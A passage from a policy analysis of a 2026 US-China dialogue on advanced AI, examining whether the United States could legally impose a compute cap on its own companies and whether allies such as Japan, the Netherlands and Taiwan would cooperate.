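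American officials want to limit the scope of the talks. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control" (both quoted in Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). An international inspectorate with access to American data centres would probably count as such a scheme. In May Bessent had said that a protocol with China should keep advanced models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. That is easier to agree on, because neither government has to limit itself.

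Trump's position has shifted. In September he dismissed calls to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", and was reluctant to add guardrails because the United States might lose its lead. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). He has been consistent only in insisting that the United States stay ahead, which an equal ceiling could not guarantee.

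Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue would include exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that the two leaders did agree on minimum guardrails there. Bessent's account the next day, however, mentioned only the military use of AI, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how even the military agreement will work.

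Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. After the meeting, Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American developers to stay ahead. The administration evidently thinks talks and competition belong together, a combination that the Chinese critics of Amodei's essay had complained about.

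In early December it was unclear whether the dialogue was working. According to Kanchwala, the South China Morning Post reported that Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen, although both governments had promised another exchange in November. Gong Ke urged the two governments to put the incident channel into practice by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

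### Could the United States bind its own companies?

A president who wanted a compute cap would also need the power to impose it. American companies own the data centres and the models, and no federal law in force limits how much compute they may use for training. President Joe Biden came closest in October 2023 with an order that used a defence production law to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The order did not limit those runs, and Trump revoked it in January 2025.

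Emergency powers would probably not be enough to impose a cap. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. A president who ordered companies to stop training would face similar lawsuits and claims for compensation. Friedman adds that Congress controls funding, several agencies would share the work, and states influence where companies can build data centres. A treaty would need approval from two-thirds of the Senate. The president could instead ask both houses to approve an agreement by simple majority, as Richard Nixon did with the 1972 limits on offensive missiles.

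Congress has bound private companies to an arms control treaty before. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and the next year Congress passed a law that let international inspectors into American chemical plants, with a warrant if the owner refused. That law is a good model for inspecting data centres, although the convention did not require the chemical industry to give up its most valuable products.

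The most relevant proposal now before members of Congress is the SAFE AI Act, which the AI policy publication Transformer describes in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It is only a discussion draft, with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. If it became law in January 2027, those measures would start in mid-2028, and Anthropic expects transformative AI to have arrived by that year.

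Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judges that strong AI laws have become much more likely, but they would still need Trump's signature.

A regulator might use a compute cap to help enforce a limit on the growth of capabilities, but the two are different. A law written for domestic safety could also be a poor basis for a reciprocal cap. If a regulator had limited American companies because larger models were dangerous, a Chinese violation would not make those models any safer, and the companies' critics could sue to keep the limit in place. For the United States to be able to match a Chinese violation, the law would have to make the limit also depend on China's compliance.

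Some companies might welcome a limit. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, say their companies have slowed internal development in recent months, and Altman says this has hurt his company's competitive position. Amodei has also called for a legal speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors. But a company can reverse a voluntary slowdown at any time, so Beijing has little reason to offer anything in return for one.

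The United States might struggle to impose a cap on its companies. China's government can direct its companies more easily, but it might struggle to prove that it had imposed a cap. Friedman doubts that it could credibly offer independent audits, honest disclosure of work linked to the military, or limits on the Party's own discretion.

### Would allies follow?

Plan A's supporters expect worldwide participation to be "surprisingly easy". Friedman thinks they overlook the interests of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union, all of which supply or host something the agreement would need. They would bargain over access to technology, exemptions, security guarantees and their companies' profits. Canada and Mongolia, which Plan A would fill with other countries' data centres, would presumably have demands too.

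The export controls on chipmaking equipment show what to expect from American allies. The United States tightened its rules in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands followed in July and September 2023, after a great deal of American pressure and even though their companies lost sales in China. A training cap could be easier for allies to accept, because few of their companies train models near the frontier, and a ceiling would let those companies catch up with the American leaders just as it would let China. A cap on installed chips would be harder, since TSMC, ASML and the Korean memory makers would lose some of their best business.

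For matching to work, allies need to keep their data centres from becoming a way around the cap and accept inspectors who can confirm this, but they don't need to exceed the cap themselves. Washington would be asking for this cooperation after urging the G20 not to govern AI at all.
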